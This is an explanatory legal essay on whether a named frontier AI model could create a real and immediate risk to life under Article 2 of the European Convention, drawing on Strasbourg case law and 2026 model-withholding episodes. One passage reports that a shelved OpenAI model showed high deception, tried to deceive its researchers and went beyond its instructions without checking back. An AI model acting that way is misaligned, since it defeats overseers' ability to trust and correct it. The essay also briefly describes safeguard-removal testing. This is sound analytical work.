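# When a specific frontier AI system could present a real and immediate risk to life under human rights law

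## The legal test and the problem of diffuse risk

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The Convention binds the member states of the Council of Europe, an older and larger organisation than the European Union, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has broken it. Article 2 limits when police and soldiers may use lethal force. The Court has also interpreted its first sentence, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law", as giving states a duty to prevent deaths they do not themselves cause. This duty covers dangers from private people and businesses, so it can cover a danger from a company developing artificial intelligence.

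It is much harder to say whether any one AI system is dangerous enough to legally oblige a government to step in. That duty depends on a real and immediate risk to life, but most warnings about advanced AI describe a diffuse risk, a danger spread over a whole population with no known victim, time or place.

### Two duties to prevent death

The registry of the European Court of Human Rights summarises the case law in its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which does not bind the judges. The guide divides the state's preventive work into two duties.

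Under the framework duty, a state must have laws, licensing and supervision that protect life in general, before any particular danger appears. For inherently dangerous industries, the Court expects rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, and it gives special weight to the public's right to information. A state that authorises such an activity must use rules and checks to reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum. If someone dies anyway, the state is responsible only if the rules or checks were inadequate, and one person's carelessness or a run of bad luck alone does not put it in breach.

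The operational duty requires the authorities to take practical steps against a particular danger to life that they know of or ought to know of. Examples include guarding a threatened witness and watching a prisoner who may attempt suicide.

The framework duty applies at all times to any activity that may put lives at risk, and a state that ignores a problem is at fault even if it was only generally aware of it. The operational duty arises only once there is a specific danger, but it then requires more of the state, because a promise to legislate next year would not protect a person in danger today. The same facts can give rise to both duties.

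A state can breach the framework duty even when no one has been named as a target. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the Court found Finland in breach because police had not taken a gun from a student who later killed people at a school. The student's internet posts contained no specific threats, but they cast doubt on the student's fitness to own a gun. The Court stressed that firearms carry a high inherent risk to life, so states must apply their safeguards against misuse rigorously.

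### The Osman test

The European Court of Human Rights set out the conditions for the operational duty in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher in London, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman, took the boy's surname and was suspected of a series of attacks on the family's property. The school told the police of its concerns at several meetings from March 1987. On 7 March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet. The Court found no breach of Article 2 because the Osmans could not point to any decisive stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

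The rule the Court laid down has several parts. The authorities must have known, or ought to have known, that another person's criminal acts put the life of one or more identified people at real and immediate risk. They must also have failed to take steps "within the scope of their powers" that one could reasonably have expected to avert the danger. A court that applies the rule therefore has five questions to answer:

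1. Was the risk real?
2. Was it immediate?
3. Whose life was at risk?
4. What did the state know, or what ought it to have known?
5. Which steps within its powers were reasonable?

The word "real" appears to concern likelihood, but the Strasbourg Court has not defined it or put a number on it. In *Osman*, it noted that none of the attacks on the family's property had threatened life, and that no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to them. English judges have disagreed about how high the threshold is. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, who thought it hopeless to look for a phrase that captures the threshold, but had no doubt that the risk in *Osman* "was a very high degree of risk". In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), a case about a psychiatric patient's suicide, the UK Supreme Court set a lower threshold, requiring a substantial or significant risk rather than a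 remote or fanciful one. For climate change, the Strasbourg Court requires a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable" threat to the life of a specific applicant.

The Court's judgments on immediacy are hard to reconcile. When a psychiatric patient in Portugal committed suicide, the Court saw no worrying signs in the days just before the death and found no breach. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the Court's case law, criticised a judgment about a suicide in Sweden for considering only the final days when the danger was persistent and foreseeable. Yet in a case about an explosion at a rubbish tip, the Court accepted that the danger was immediate even though an expert report had described it almost two years earlier. The Court has also loosened the immediacy requirement in domestic violence cases, because abuse tends to recur and can turn lethal at any point. *Recognising the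 Imminence of Suicide Risk* (Garahan, 2025) proposes applying the reasoning of those cases to mentally ill offenders. An AI model that the public can use every day looks more like the rubbish tip than like the patient in Portugal, because any danger it poses is continuous and nobody can say on which day the harm would come.

In Osman, the Court was strict about whose life was at risk. Paget-Lewis had reportedly spoken of doing "a sort of Hungerford", a reference to the 1987 massacre in that English town. The Court thought this threat more likely concerned the school's deputy head, whom Paget-Lewis mainly blamed for losing his post, so it did not count as notice of a danger to the Osmans. On the night he attacked the Osmans, Paget-Lewis also went to the deputy head's home, where he wounded him and killed his son. Later judgments extended the duty to members of the public whom nobody could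 have identified in advance, such as the potential victims of dangerous prisoners on leave.

According to Matrix Chambers' *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine*, the Court held in July 2026 that Ukraine had violated Article 2 after a train killed a ten-year-old boy at an unofficial railway crossing. Local residents had used the crossing for many years, and the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures against its known dangers. As in the prisoner cases, nobody could have identified the victim beforehand, but the source of danger was known. This supports an argument about one AI system, which is also a known source, more than an argument about AI in general.

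The Court tries to avoid hindsight by judging a state on what it knew or should have known at the time. A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and the Osman judges thought it unreasonable to expect police officers to see a danger that a specialist had not seen. A government could make a similar argument if the experts who tested an AI model had judged it safe. What a state "ought" to have known is less settled. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, distinguishes different ways of assessing it. A court can consider what could have been known from the science of the time, what the authorities would have learned from the inquiries the law expected of them, or only what they should have concluded from the information they already had. The last approach is the most favourable to the state, but it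 leaves a government that never asks for information less exposed to liability than one that does.

A state must respond reasonably to a known risk. In *Osman*, the Court held that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and later judgments repeat that limit. A state is not in breach if it took suitable measures that failed, though since *Kurt v. Austria* (2021) the Court also examines whether the authorities assessed the risk properly. The British government had argued in *Osman* that only gross dereliction or wilful disregard would breach the duty. The Court rejected that argument and held that the authorities' failure to do all that could reasonably be expected of them was enough for a breach.

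The phrase "within the scope of their powers" may matter a great deal for AI. The London police reasonably believed they did not have enough suspicion for a lawful arrest, and the Court did not blame them for not making one. A government with no legal power to stop the release of a model could make the same defence. The dispute would then be about the framework duty, and why the government had never given itself that power.

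A claim would not fail merely because no criminal was involved. The original wording in Osman concerned the criminal acts of a third party, which would fit a terrorist who uses a chatbot but not a system that causes deaths through a malfunction. The Court has since applied the operational duty to suicide, and states' duties of prevention also cover industrial accidents and natural disasters.

### What a frontier AI system is, and who tests it

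A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the products built on it, such as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The developer trains the model on a very large amount of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the numbers that make up the trained model, called its weights, can run it without the developer. The model learns some biology, chemistry and programming during training. The developer does not decide in advance exactly how much the model will be able to do with this knowledge, and has to find out by testing.

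A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give someone real help in causing mass harm, such as through a biological or cyber attack. Testers usually first identify the stages of an attack that are hard for untrained people, since help matters most there, and then measure the model's performance on those stages. The cheapest method is a set of expert questions with known answers. A more realistic one is a practical task, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test. The most expensive is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a harmless substitute for the dangerous task with the model's help, while another group has only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift".

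The strength of such a result as evidence depends partly on how the model was tested. Testers often remove the model's safeguards, the measures that stop its dangerous capabilities from being used, such as filters on requests and answers. This shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers also give the model tools, good instructions and repeated attempts, since testing with minimal effort can make a capable model look harmless. The developer compares the results with a threshold in its own safety policy, and a model that crosses it should get stronger safeguards before release. Other testers then try to break those safeguards.

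Even a thorough evaluation gives only part of what a court would need. A rough estimate of the deaths that a model might add would look like this:

expected extra deaths = number of attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success with the model's help × deaths per successful attack

The capability tests mainly help estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, and the attacks on the safeguards help estimate the chance of getting past them. Estimating how many people will try is a job for police and intelligence services, and nobody knows the number well. A finding that a model "could help" build a weapon is therefore far from enough to show that anyone will die.

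The state usually learns all this second-hand. The developer holds the weights, chooses the tests, runs most of them before the public knows the model exists, and decides what to put in the published summary. Some governments have their own testing institutes, but these depend largely on the access and time that companies give them. Most European states have no such institute, and the leading developers are mainly American and Chinese. This makes it uncertain what a state "ought to have known". A court that considers only the information the government already held may find very little. To count what the state would have learned by asking, the court would have to decide whether the state had a duty to ask. The Court has sometimes eased the burden of proof for families because only the authorities held the facts about a dangerous site. With a frontier model, a private company holds them, and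 the government may know little more than the family does.

### A small chance of many deaths

Consider an invented example. A country has 68 million residents. Its government receives a credible estimate that, in the year after its release, a certain AI model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people there. Everyone in the country is equally exposed. The expected number of deaths is

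0.01 × 10,000 = 100

and the risk to each resident is

100 ÷ 68,000,000 = 1 in 680,000.

Both figures are correct, but they support different answers on whether the risk is "real". A one-in-a-hundred chance of 10,000 deaths is hardly fanciful, and a safety regulator would want to act on such odds at a chemical plant. For any single resident, however, the risk is well below the yearly risk of dying on the roads in Britain or France. It would fall far short of the "very high degree of risk" that Lord Phillips had in mind. The wording of Osman does not require a court to multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill. Courts developed the test in cases with one or a few people in danger, where the risk to the victim and the risk of the event are nearly the same.

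The example also strains the question of whose life is at risk. Suppose that the same attack, with the same 1% chance, could strike only one town of 10,000 people and would kill all of them. The expected number of deaths is still 100, but each inhabitant now faces a risk of 1 in 100, which is 6,800 times higher. A court would find it much easier to say that the inhabitants of that town were at risk. Spreading the danger over the whole country saves no lives, yet it makes the legal claim far weaker, because no resident can show a danger greater than anyone else's. (A person who complains to Strasbourg must also have victim status, a separate requirement.)

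The Court considered a similar problem, outside Article 2, in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). People living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence and claimed a right to have a court hear them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duties to regulate AI, notes that the applicants failed to show a danger to themselves that was specific, grave and imminent. Residents in the invented example have a weaker connection to the danger than people living near a reactor, since they can point only to their nationality or to living among 68 million people.

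*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the Osman threshold is too restrictive for grave but uncertain threats, and proposes a precautionary approach under which a lack of scientific certainty would not excuse a state from acting. The proposal relies on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's General Comment No. 36 refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and the Committee has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. This is a good argument for regulating AI before a disaster, but a weaker one for changing the operational duty under the European Convention, because the Committee's views do not bind the Strasbourg Court and its endorsement of precaution concerned the environment. The regulation that the article calls for also fits better under the framework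 duty, which has never required an immediate risk. A claimant who wants a government to stop a particular model now would still have to meet the Osman threshold.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have applied the Osman test to a frontier AI system. The most recent notable cases listed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2*, from October and November 2026, include one about an ambulance crew that would not enter a Roma village without police protection and one about a fatal acid attack on a Ukrainian activist. *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, the Council of Europe's guidance on how both treaties relate to AI, expects the Court to apply the Convention to AI cases. It cites Osman for the principle that states may have to take operational steps against foreseeable risks, but does not specify how likely, imminent or concentrated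 such a risk would have to be.

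## Two judgments on known hazards

Because there is no judgment on AI to follow, a court would look to cases in which experts had described a danger before it killed anyone. One concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul that threatened a few households on a hillside. The other concerned toxic waste that criminals, businesses and residents dumped and burned across part of southern Italy, in an area of about 2.9 million people. Both states lost, although the Italian applicants could show far less about how the danger would harm each of them.

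### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the seventeen-judge panel that decides the Court's most important cases, ruled on *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* in 2004. Four Istanbul districts had used a rubbish tip in Ümraniye since the early 1970s. At first the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away, but people gradually built houses around and below the tip without permission. Maşallah Öneryıldız built one in 1988 and lived there with twelve relatives.

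In April 1991 Ümraniye's district council asked a local court to appoint experts to inspect the tip. It wanted evidence to claim damages from the city council and the other districts. The experts reported on 7 May 1991. They found houses fifty metres from the mountain of refuse, with no wall or fence in between, and warned that some twenty contagious diseases might spread. They explained that rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when mixed with air in a certain proportion, and that the tip had no system to collect and burn the gas. They wrote "May God preserve us" of an explosion, which could do great damage to the houses nearby.

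By late June the four councils, the governor of Istanbul and the Prime Minister's Environment Office knew of the report. The Environment Office urged the local authorities to make the tip comply with the regulations. The city council and two of the districts instead asked the court to set the report aside, arguing that the experts had drawn it up without their knowledge, but they did not pursue the request. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye applied to have the tip closed. The city council opposed this too, arguing that the district had done nothing to clean up the site.

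Ümraniye then gave notice that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May 1993. On 28 April, almost two years after the report, the methane exploded. The refuse slid downhill and buried about ten houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine close relatives of Öneryıldız. A month later the district council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it."

Turkey argued in Strasbourg that nobody had shown the danger to be immediate, and that states should deal with problems of this kind through general policies. The Grand Chamber replied that neither the reality nor the immediacy of the danger was in dispute. It found that the risk of an explosion had existed long before the experts described it and, since the tip kept operating in the same conditions, could only have grown until the explosion. On this reasoning, a danger can be immediate throughout a two-year period even if nobody could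 have predicted the day on which people would die.

The Court also thought the departments in charge of the tip must have known about methane, because regulations of March 1991 dealt with it expressly. It found that various authorities knew of the danger no later than 27 May 1991, when the councils received the report.

The report was strong evidence because it dealt with one specific site and explained how that site could kill people. Readers could see who was in danger, since the houses stood fifty metres away. The fault also had a fairly cheap remedy, a system of pipes to draw off the gas, which Turkish regulations already required. The Court accepted that it should not tell Istanbul how to solve its housing problems, but thought installing gas extraction in time could have worked without taking an excessive share of the state's resources. This answered the government's complaint that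 the judges expected it to move a whole settlement and a working tip overnight. The experts' warning, as the Court quoted it, contained no date, probability or estimate of deaths, and the Court did not ask for any.

Several of Turkey's other arguments could come up again in a dispute about AI. The government said that the report was contested and had never counted as evidence in Turkish law. The Court saw the attempts to set the report aside as a quarrel between authorities over their powers, or as delaying tactics, and gave them no weight. The government also blamed Öneryıldız for choosing to live beside a tip, and experts whom the prosecutor appointed after the disaster had put a quarter of the blame on the residents. The Court rejected this argument because the authorities had let the family live there undisturbed, taxed them and supplied them with public services. It also held that even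 fully informing the residents would not have absolved the state without practical measures against the explosion.

Turkey also warned that if Article 2 covered accidents like this one, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might amount to a violation. The Court answered that Article 2 applies to any activity, public or private, that may put life at risk, and that the nature of the danger matters when judges decide whether the state did enough.

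The European Court of Human Rights found breaches of both duties to prevent death. Under the operational duty, the authorities owed the residents "preventive operational measures" because they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. The framework was also defective, since the tip had opened and operated in breach of technical standards and without coherent supervision. The Court found a further breach in the criminal trial of two mayors, which ended in suspended fines worth about €9.70 and did not address their responsibility for the deaths.

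### The mudslide at Tyrnauz

*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a natural hazard. A mudslide in 1999 had damaged the dam that protected Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus. A state institute that studied mountain hazards repeatedly asked officials to repair the dam and post observers upstream to raise the alarm. The officials did neither. In July 2000 mudslides hit the town again, and at least eight people died. In *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, Heri (2025) sums up Russia's breach as a failure to put land-planning and emergency relief policies into effect before a deadly mudslide.

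Like the Ümraniye report, the specialists' warnings concerned a known place, a known mechanism and the people who lived in its path, and they proposed a modest remedy, observation posts. The Turkish authorities had set up the tip and authorised its use, which the Court said strengthened their duty. But the mudslide was a natural hazard, and the Court allows states more discretion over natural hazards than over dangers that people create. The Court still found against Russia because the hazard was a recurring one in a distinct inhabited area and the authorities had no good reason for ignoring the advice.

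People make AI models, so the wider latitude that states have for natural disasters should not apply to them. A European government might still argue that a model an American or Chinese company built without its permission is more like the mudslide than the rubbish tip. The Italian case weakens that argument, because Italy had not authorised the activity at issue either.

### The threshold from the climate case

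The Court considered a much wider danger in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and several of its members complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The Grand Chamber decided the case under Article 8, the right to private and family life. It did not rule on whether Switzerland had breached Article 2, but it did state what Article 2 would require.

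Wadud (2024) quotes the passage. The claimant needs a "real and imminent" risk to life. For climate change, the Court reads this as a threat that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and that also has "an element of material and temporal proximity" to the harm complained of. The threat must therefore be close to the claimant, and close in time. (In these later judgments the Court writes "imminent" where it wrote "immediate" in *Öneryıldız*, and nothing in its reasoning seems to turn on the change.)

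It is uncertain how close in time the danger must be. The wording only partly supports Wadud's view that there has been a significant move away from imminence towards a more liberal standard of foreseeable risk. The Court said the test must be read in light of the grave risk that the effects of climate change will be inevitable and irreversible, and the likelihood that they will become more frequent and severe. That relaxes the test for a danger that builds up slowly. But the judges kept the word "imminent" and added closeness in time as an element of it, so a danger merely foreseeable at some future date would not obviously qualify. Judge Eicke, who dissented, thought the effects of climate change plainly too remote to engage Article 2.

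Older cases were stricter. Wadud's example is *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), a flood case in which the imminence of the risk depended on whether the applicants were present when the water entered their homes.

The threshold applies to activities that are by their very nature capable of putting someone's life at risk. Earlier examples included nuclear tests and waste sites. In the climate judgment, the Grand Chamber put complaints about climate policy in the same category, although greenhouse gases come largely from everyday activities such as driving and heating. After that judgment, it would be hard to exclude a general-purpose AI model only because most of its uses, such as drafting letters and computer code, are harmless.

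### Toxic waste in Campania

Less than a year later, the European Court of Human Rights applied the definition from the climate case to pollution in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerns the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area of ninety municipalities around Naples and Caserta. For decades, criminal groups, companies and residents illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there. Much of it was hazardous, and some came from factories in northern Italy.

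A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988, and that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups told Parliament about the systematic burial of hazardous waste, and the state kept this testimony secret until 2013. Between 2000 and 2002 the regional environment agency found about 980 illegal dumps. Italy did not adopt a general measure to establish the extent of the contamination until December 2013.

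The danger was much more diffuse and varied than at Ümraniye. The waste lay mainly on private land, and its many sources differed in size, in the pollutants they released and in how people were exposed to them. The Court acknowledged that most of its environmental cases had concerned a single identified source and a more or less limited area. It also noted that the activity took place entirely outside the law, so there was no licensed operator whose supervision it could examine.

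Italy did not seriously deny that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life, but argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The Court upheld the complaints of seven people, of whom four had cancer and two had respiratory problems. The annex to the judgment lists no illness for the seventh, Mario Cannavacciuolo, although his lawyers submitted documents showing that he had been contaminated with dioxin by 2007.

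The judges had no doubt that uncontrolled dumping and burning of hazardous waste is inherently dangerous. They then looked at what the authorities knew. In early health studies, researchers had not established a definite link between the waste and particular diseases, but they had raised credible concerns about life-threatening effects and called for urgent research. The Court also noted that in 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its staff in the area, even though the Italian authorities had made little information available. Given this evidence and the nature of the activity, the Court accepted that the risk was serious, genuine and ascertainable.

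The Court held that the risk was imminent because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the state itself had identified as affected, and because the pollution had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades". Their exposure was close in time, although none of them could say that death was near, because cancer can take many years to develop. The Court therefore relied heavily on the official list of municipalities. Nine applicants who lived outside the listed municipalities, some in towns surrounded by them, failed for lack of evidence that their homes were affected.

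Once the Court was satisfied that the applicants were exposed to such a risk, it did not require proof that a particular substance had made each of them ill. It contrasted the case with *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), about workers who had handled asbestos at a state-run ship repair yard. According to the guide by the Court's registry, Article 2 did not apply to the former shipyard employees because their conditions were neither life-threatening nor an inevitable step towards the cancer that asbestos causes. The two outcomes are hard to reconcile, since the shipyard workers could identify the substance that endangered them and the people of Campania often could not. One possible distinction is that the pollution in Campania was still going on.

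The passage on scientific uncertainty is probably the most useful one for a claim about AI. Taking a precautionary approach, the European Court of Human Rights held that uncertainty about the precise effects on a particular applicant could not cancel the duty to protect. One of the most important parts of that duty is investigating the risk and assessing its seriousness. If uncertainty were a defence, a state could fail to investigate and then rely on the resulting ignorance to deny that it ever had a duty. The ruling partly answers the worry that a government is safer if it never asks for information. However, the Court's reasoning depended on the fact that the general risk "had been known for a long time".

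Heri regards *Cannavacciuolo* as important but not revolutionary. It was the first pollution case in which the Court found a breach of Article 2. Earlier claims had repeatedly failed because the applicants could not prove causation, and Heri argues that a real and imminent risk can now take the place of that proof. Heri also notes that the Court stepped in only after decades of state inaction. A chamber judgment carries less authority than one from the Grand Chamber, but all seven judges found a breach of Article 2, including Judge Eicke, who had thought climate change too remote.

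### Which duty Italy breached

The Court did not say in its conclusions whether Italy had breached the operational duty or the framework duty. It held that Italy had not shown the diligence that such a serious situation required, or shown that it had done all that could be expected of it to protect the applicants' lives. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), a short notice of the outcome, also refers only to a failure to deal with the dumping.

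The reasoning shows signs of both duties. The Court asked what the authorities knew and whether there was a real and imminent risk, as it does under the operational duty. It also declined to examine separately whether Italy had adequate laws for prosecuting the polluters, which suggests that the breach lay mainly in what officials did and failed to do. But the steps it expected were much broader than guarding a threatened witness. Italy had to map the contamination and manage the risks it found, study the effects on health, act against the dumping and inform residents in good time. The Court wanted a "systematic, coordinated, and comprehensive response", and it gave Italy two years from the date the judgment becomes final to introduce general measures, including an overall strategy and an independent body to monitor it. Such a continuing programme looks more like the framework duty. The best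 reading is that a specific and known danger gave rise to the duty, and the size of the danger determined how much the state had to organise.

Neither of the two judges who wrote separate opinions addressed the question. Judge Krenc agreed with the outcome and wrote only about when associations should be able to sue. Judge Serghides disagreed on that point and objected that the Court had left some complaints unexamined, but he fully supported the reasoning on Article 2. He described due diligence as a single standard and quoted a 2024 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that lists regulation and supervision alongside contingency plans and damage reduction. If the Strasbourg Court adopted that view, the distinction between the two duties would matter less.

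The silence matters to anyone who wants a state to act before an AI system has killed someone. At Ümraniye people had died, so Article 2 plainly applied, and the judges needed the real and immediate risk only to establish the operational duty. The successful applicants in Campania were alive. According to the guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, Article 2 applies to survivors if an inherently dangerous activity put their lives at real and imminent risk, or if they suffered life-threatening injuries. One of its examples of a threat that had not yet caused harm is a man who tried to break down his victim's door with an axe. A living claimant in Strasbourg may therefore have to show an imminent risk even when relying on the framework duty to complain about weak laws and supervision.

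### How far the analogy with AI holds

Suppose a European government receives a credible evaluation showing that one named model, already on sale to the public, gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. This evaluation resembles the 1991 report in some respects. It identifies a single source of danger and explains at least part of how that source could kill. It also points to remedies, since the developer could strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the government disputed the findings but never followed up its objections, it would be in much the same position as the Istanbul councils. Only publishing a warning would not be enough either, if practical measures were available.

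The resemblance is weaker in how the harm would happen. Methane builds up and explodes without anyone intending it, whereas a model's knowledge of biology causes harm only if someone decides to misuse it, gets past the safeguards and succeeds at the remaining practical work. *Cannavacciuolo* is a slightly closer match here, because the danger also came from private people who broke the law, and the state still had to act against them. But they had been dumping waste for decades, and the soil, water and air were already contaminated, so the remaining uncertainty was about the effect on each resident. With an untested misuse of AI, it is uncertain whether anyone will be exposed at all.

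This limits how far a claimant could rely on the precautionary passage. The Court used precaution to deal with doubts about the effects of a hazard that everyone agreed existed, not to establish that the hazard existed. Still, a government that had a credible evaluation and chose not to investigate further could hardly argue that the science was unsettled.

Location is another difficulty, because in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court described imminence as including the physical proximity of the threat. The tip was fifty metres from the nearest houses, and the pollution in Campania covered listed municipalities. A model may run on servers on another continent while its possible victims live anywhere. A claimant could argue that proximity depends on where the harm would occur, and that an epidemic could reach anyone. But everyone would then be close to the danger and the proximity requirement would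 no longer exclude any claim, so a court is unlikely to accept this argument readily.

A narrower finding would fit much better. If testers showed that a model could take control of the ventilators in a particular group of hospitals, the patients on those machines would be almost as easy to identify as the residents below the tip.

The Campania judgment shows that a state can have a duty to protect life even when a large population is exposed to the risk. The Court accepted a risk that affected an area of 2.9 million people, without quantifying how much the pollution had raised any one applicant's chance of dying. Scale also increased what Italy had to do, because the Court relied on the magnitude and complexity of the pollution when it called for a comprehensive plan to inform the public. The explosion at Ümraniye could only reach the houses below the tip, whereas people in many countries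 can use the same AI model on the same day. Once a state has a duty to act, the model's wider reach is a reason to require more of that state.

The European Court of Human Rights said, citing *Budayeva*, that the extent of the state's obligations depends on where the threat comes from, what kind of risk it is and how far it can be reduced. Cleaning up ninety municipalities takes many years, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change a filter or switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards and no later order can recall the copies, so the risk is easy to reduce only before release.

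In *Öneryıldız*, the danger at the rubbish tip could only grow, because the waste kept rotting and nobody changed anything. A model's risk can rise or fall after an evaluation, as users discover new weaknesses and the developer repairs them. To show that the risk is immediate, a claimant would therefore need fairly recent evidence about the model with its current safeguards.

Turkey had almost two years to act, and Italy had about two decades. Developers often replace a model within months, so a government that took as long as either would be responding to a system that few people still used. The Court regards a timely response as essential, and a short-lived hazard would call for a faster one. But a government that had known of the danger for only six weeks would have a much better excuse than Italy did, which would make a claimant's case harder.

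The closest parallel to Campania would be an AI system that was already harming some of its users while the company kept it running. The exposure would then be present and continuing. What the system had done to each particular person would still be uncertain, but the Court was willing to leave that question open in 2025.

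## Dangerous capabilities found before release

Most evidence about a dangerous AI model comes from tests its developer runs before release, when the model has not yet harmed anyone. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each held back or restricted a model after such tests. A court would find these episodes more useful than general warnings about AI, because each concerned one named model. But European governments may learn little about such a model, and its developer may release it, or a similar one, within weeks.

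### Three models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on its tests, Anthropic gave a large increase in capabilities as the reason. The main worry was that the model could be used for hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. Anthropic published 244 pages about the model but gave access only to Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, so that its members could repair software first.

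A month later European Union officials still had no access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli heads the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. She nevertheless told Parliament on 6 May that her office's analysis showed "significant capabilities", and that other models would soon have them too. After that public hearing, a European government could hardly claim it hadn't heard of the danger. But without access, the AI Office could not measure how reliably the model broke into particular systems.

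By June Anthropic had released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. The US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to both that month. The public had been safe from Mythos Preview in April because they could not use it, but their safety from Fable 5 depended on whether its safeguards worked.

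Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September for a similar reason. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it at first, and Google voluntarily gave the US government early access. The newspaper reported no similar offer to European governments. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

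The hospital flaw is the most specific danger in these episodes because the people at risk are patients of hospitals that run one piece of software. But a health ministry's obvious step is to make sure those hospitals install the repair, which it would have to do no matter who found the flaw. The model itself matters under Article 2 mainly if it lets attackers find such flaws faster than hospitals can fix them.

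OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, rather than because it had a skill that attackers could use. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, a few hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (TheWrap, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. By November the company had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

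A claimant would have to identify a setting in which deception or unauthorised action could kill, such as a hospital where the model controls equipment, because neither fault is enough to show how anyone would die. Cancelling the release did not remove every risk, because OpenAI could still run the model internally. Jain told reporters that development had to be safe inside the company as well.

### Biological safeguards since 2025

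Developers had begun to take precautions over biological weapons a year earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional" and saying that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and in August with GPT-5. Neither company had established that its models gave novices significant help with such weapons.

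By late 2026 such safeguards were common on leading public models. Fable 5 blocks high-risk biology requests, and Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels of model capability related to these weapons and pairs them with measures to secure model weights and limit deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons.

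Anthropic's stated reason in 2025 was that it could not rule out a danger. That is enough to justify adding safeguards under its safety policy, but the Osman test requires a claimant to show that the risk is real. A developer's inability to rule out a danger is a good reason for a government to investigate, and after *Cannavacciuolo* the government may have a duty to do so, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would help someone to kill.

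### When a test result counts as state knowledge

A government can most easily learn of a dangerous capability when a system crosses a threshold in its developer's published safety framework, because the developer may announce it. But the developer also sets the threshold, chooses the tests and can revise both. When a company calls its own product dangerous, it seems to speak against its commercial interest, which would normally make the statement more credible. But the statement also advertises how powerful the product is, so a court would want to see the tests behind it.

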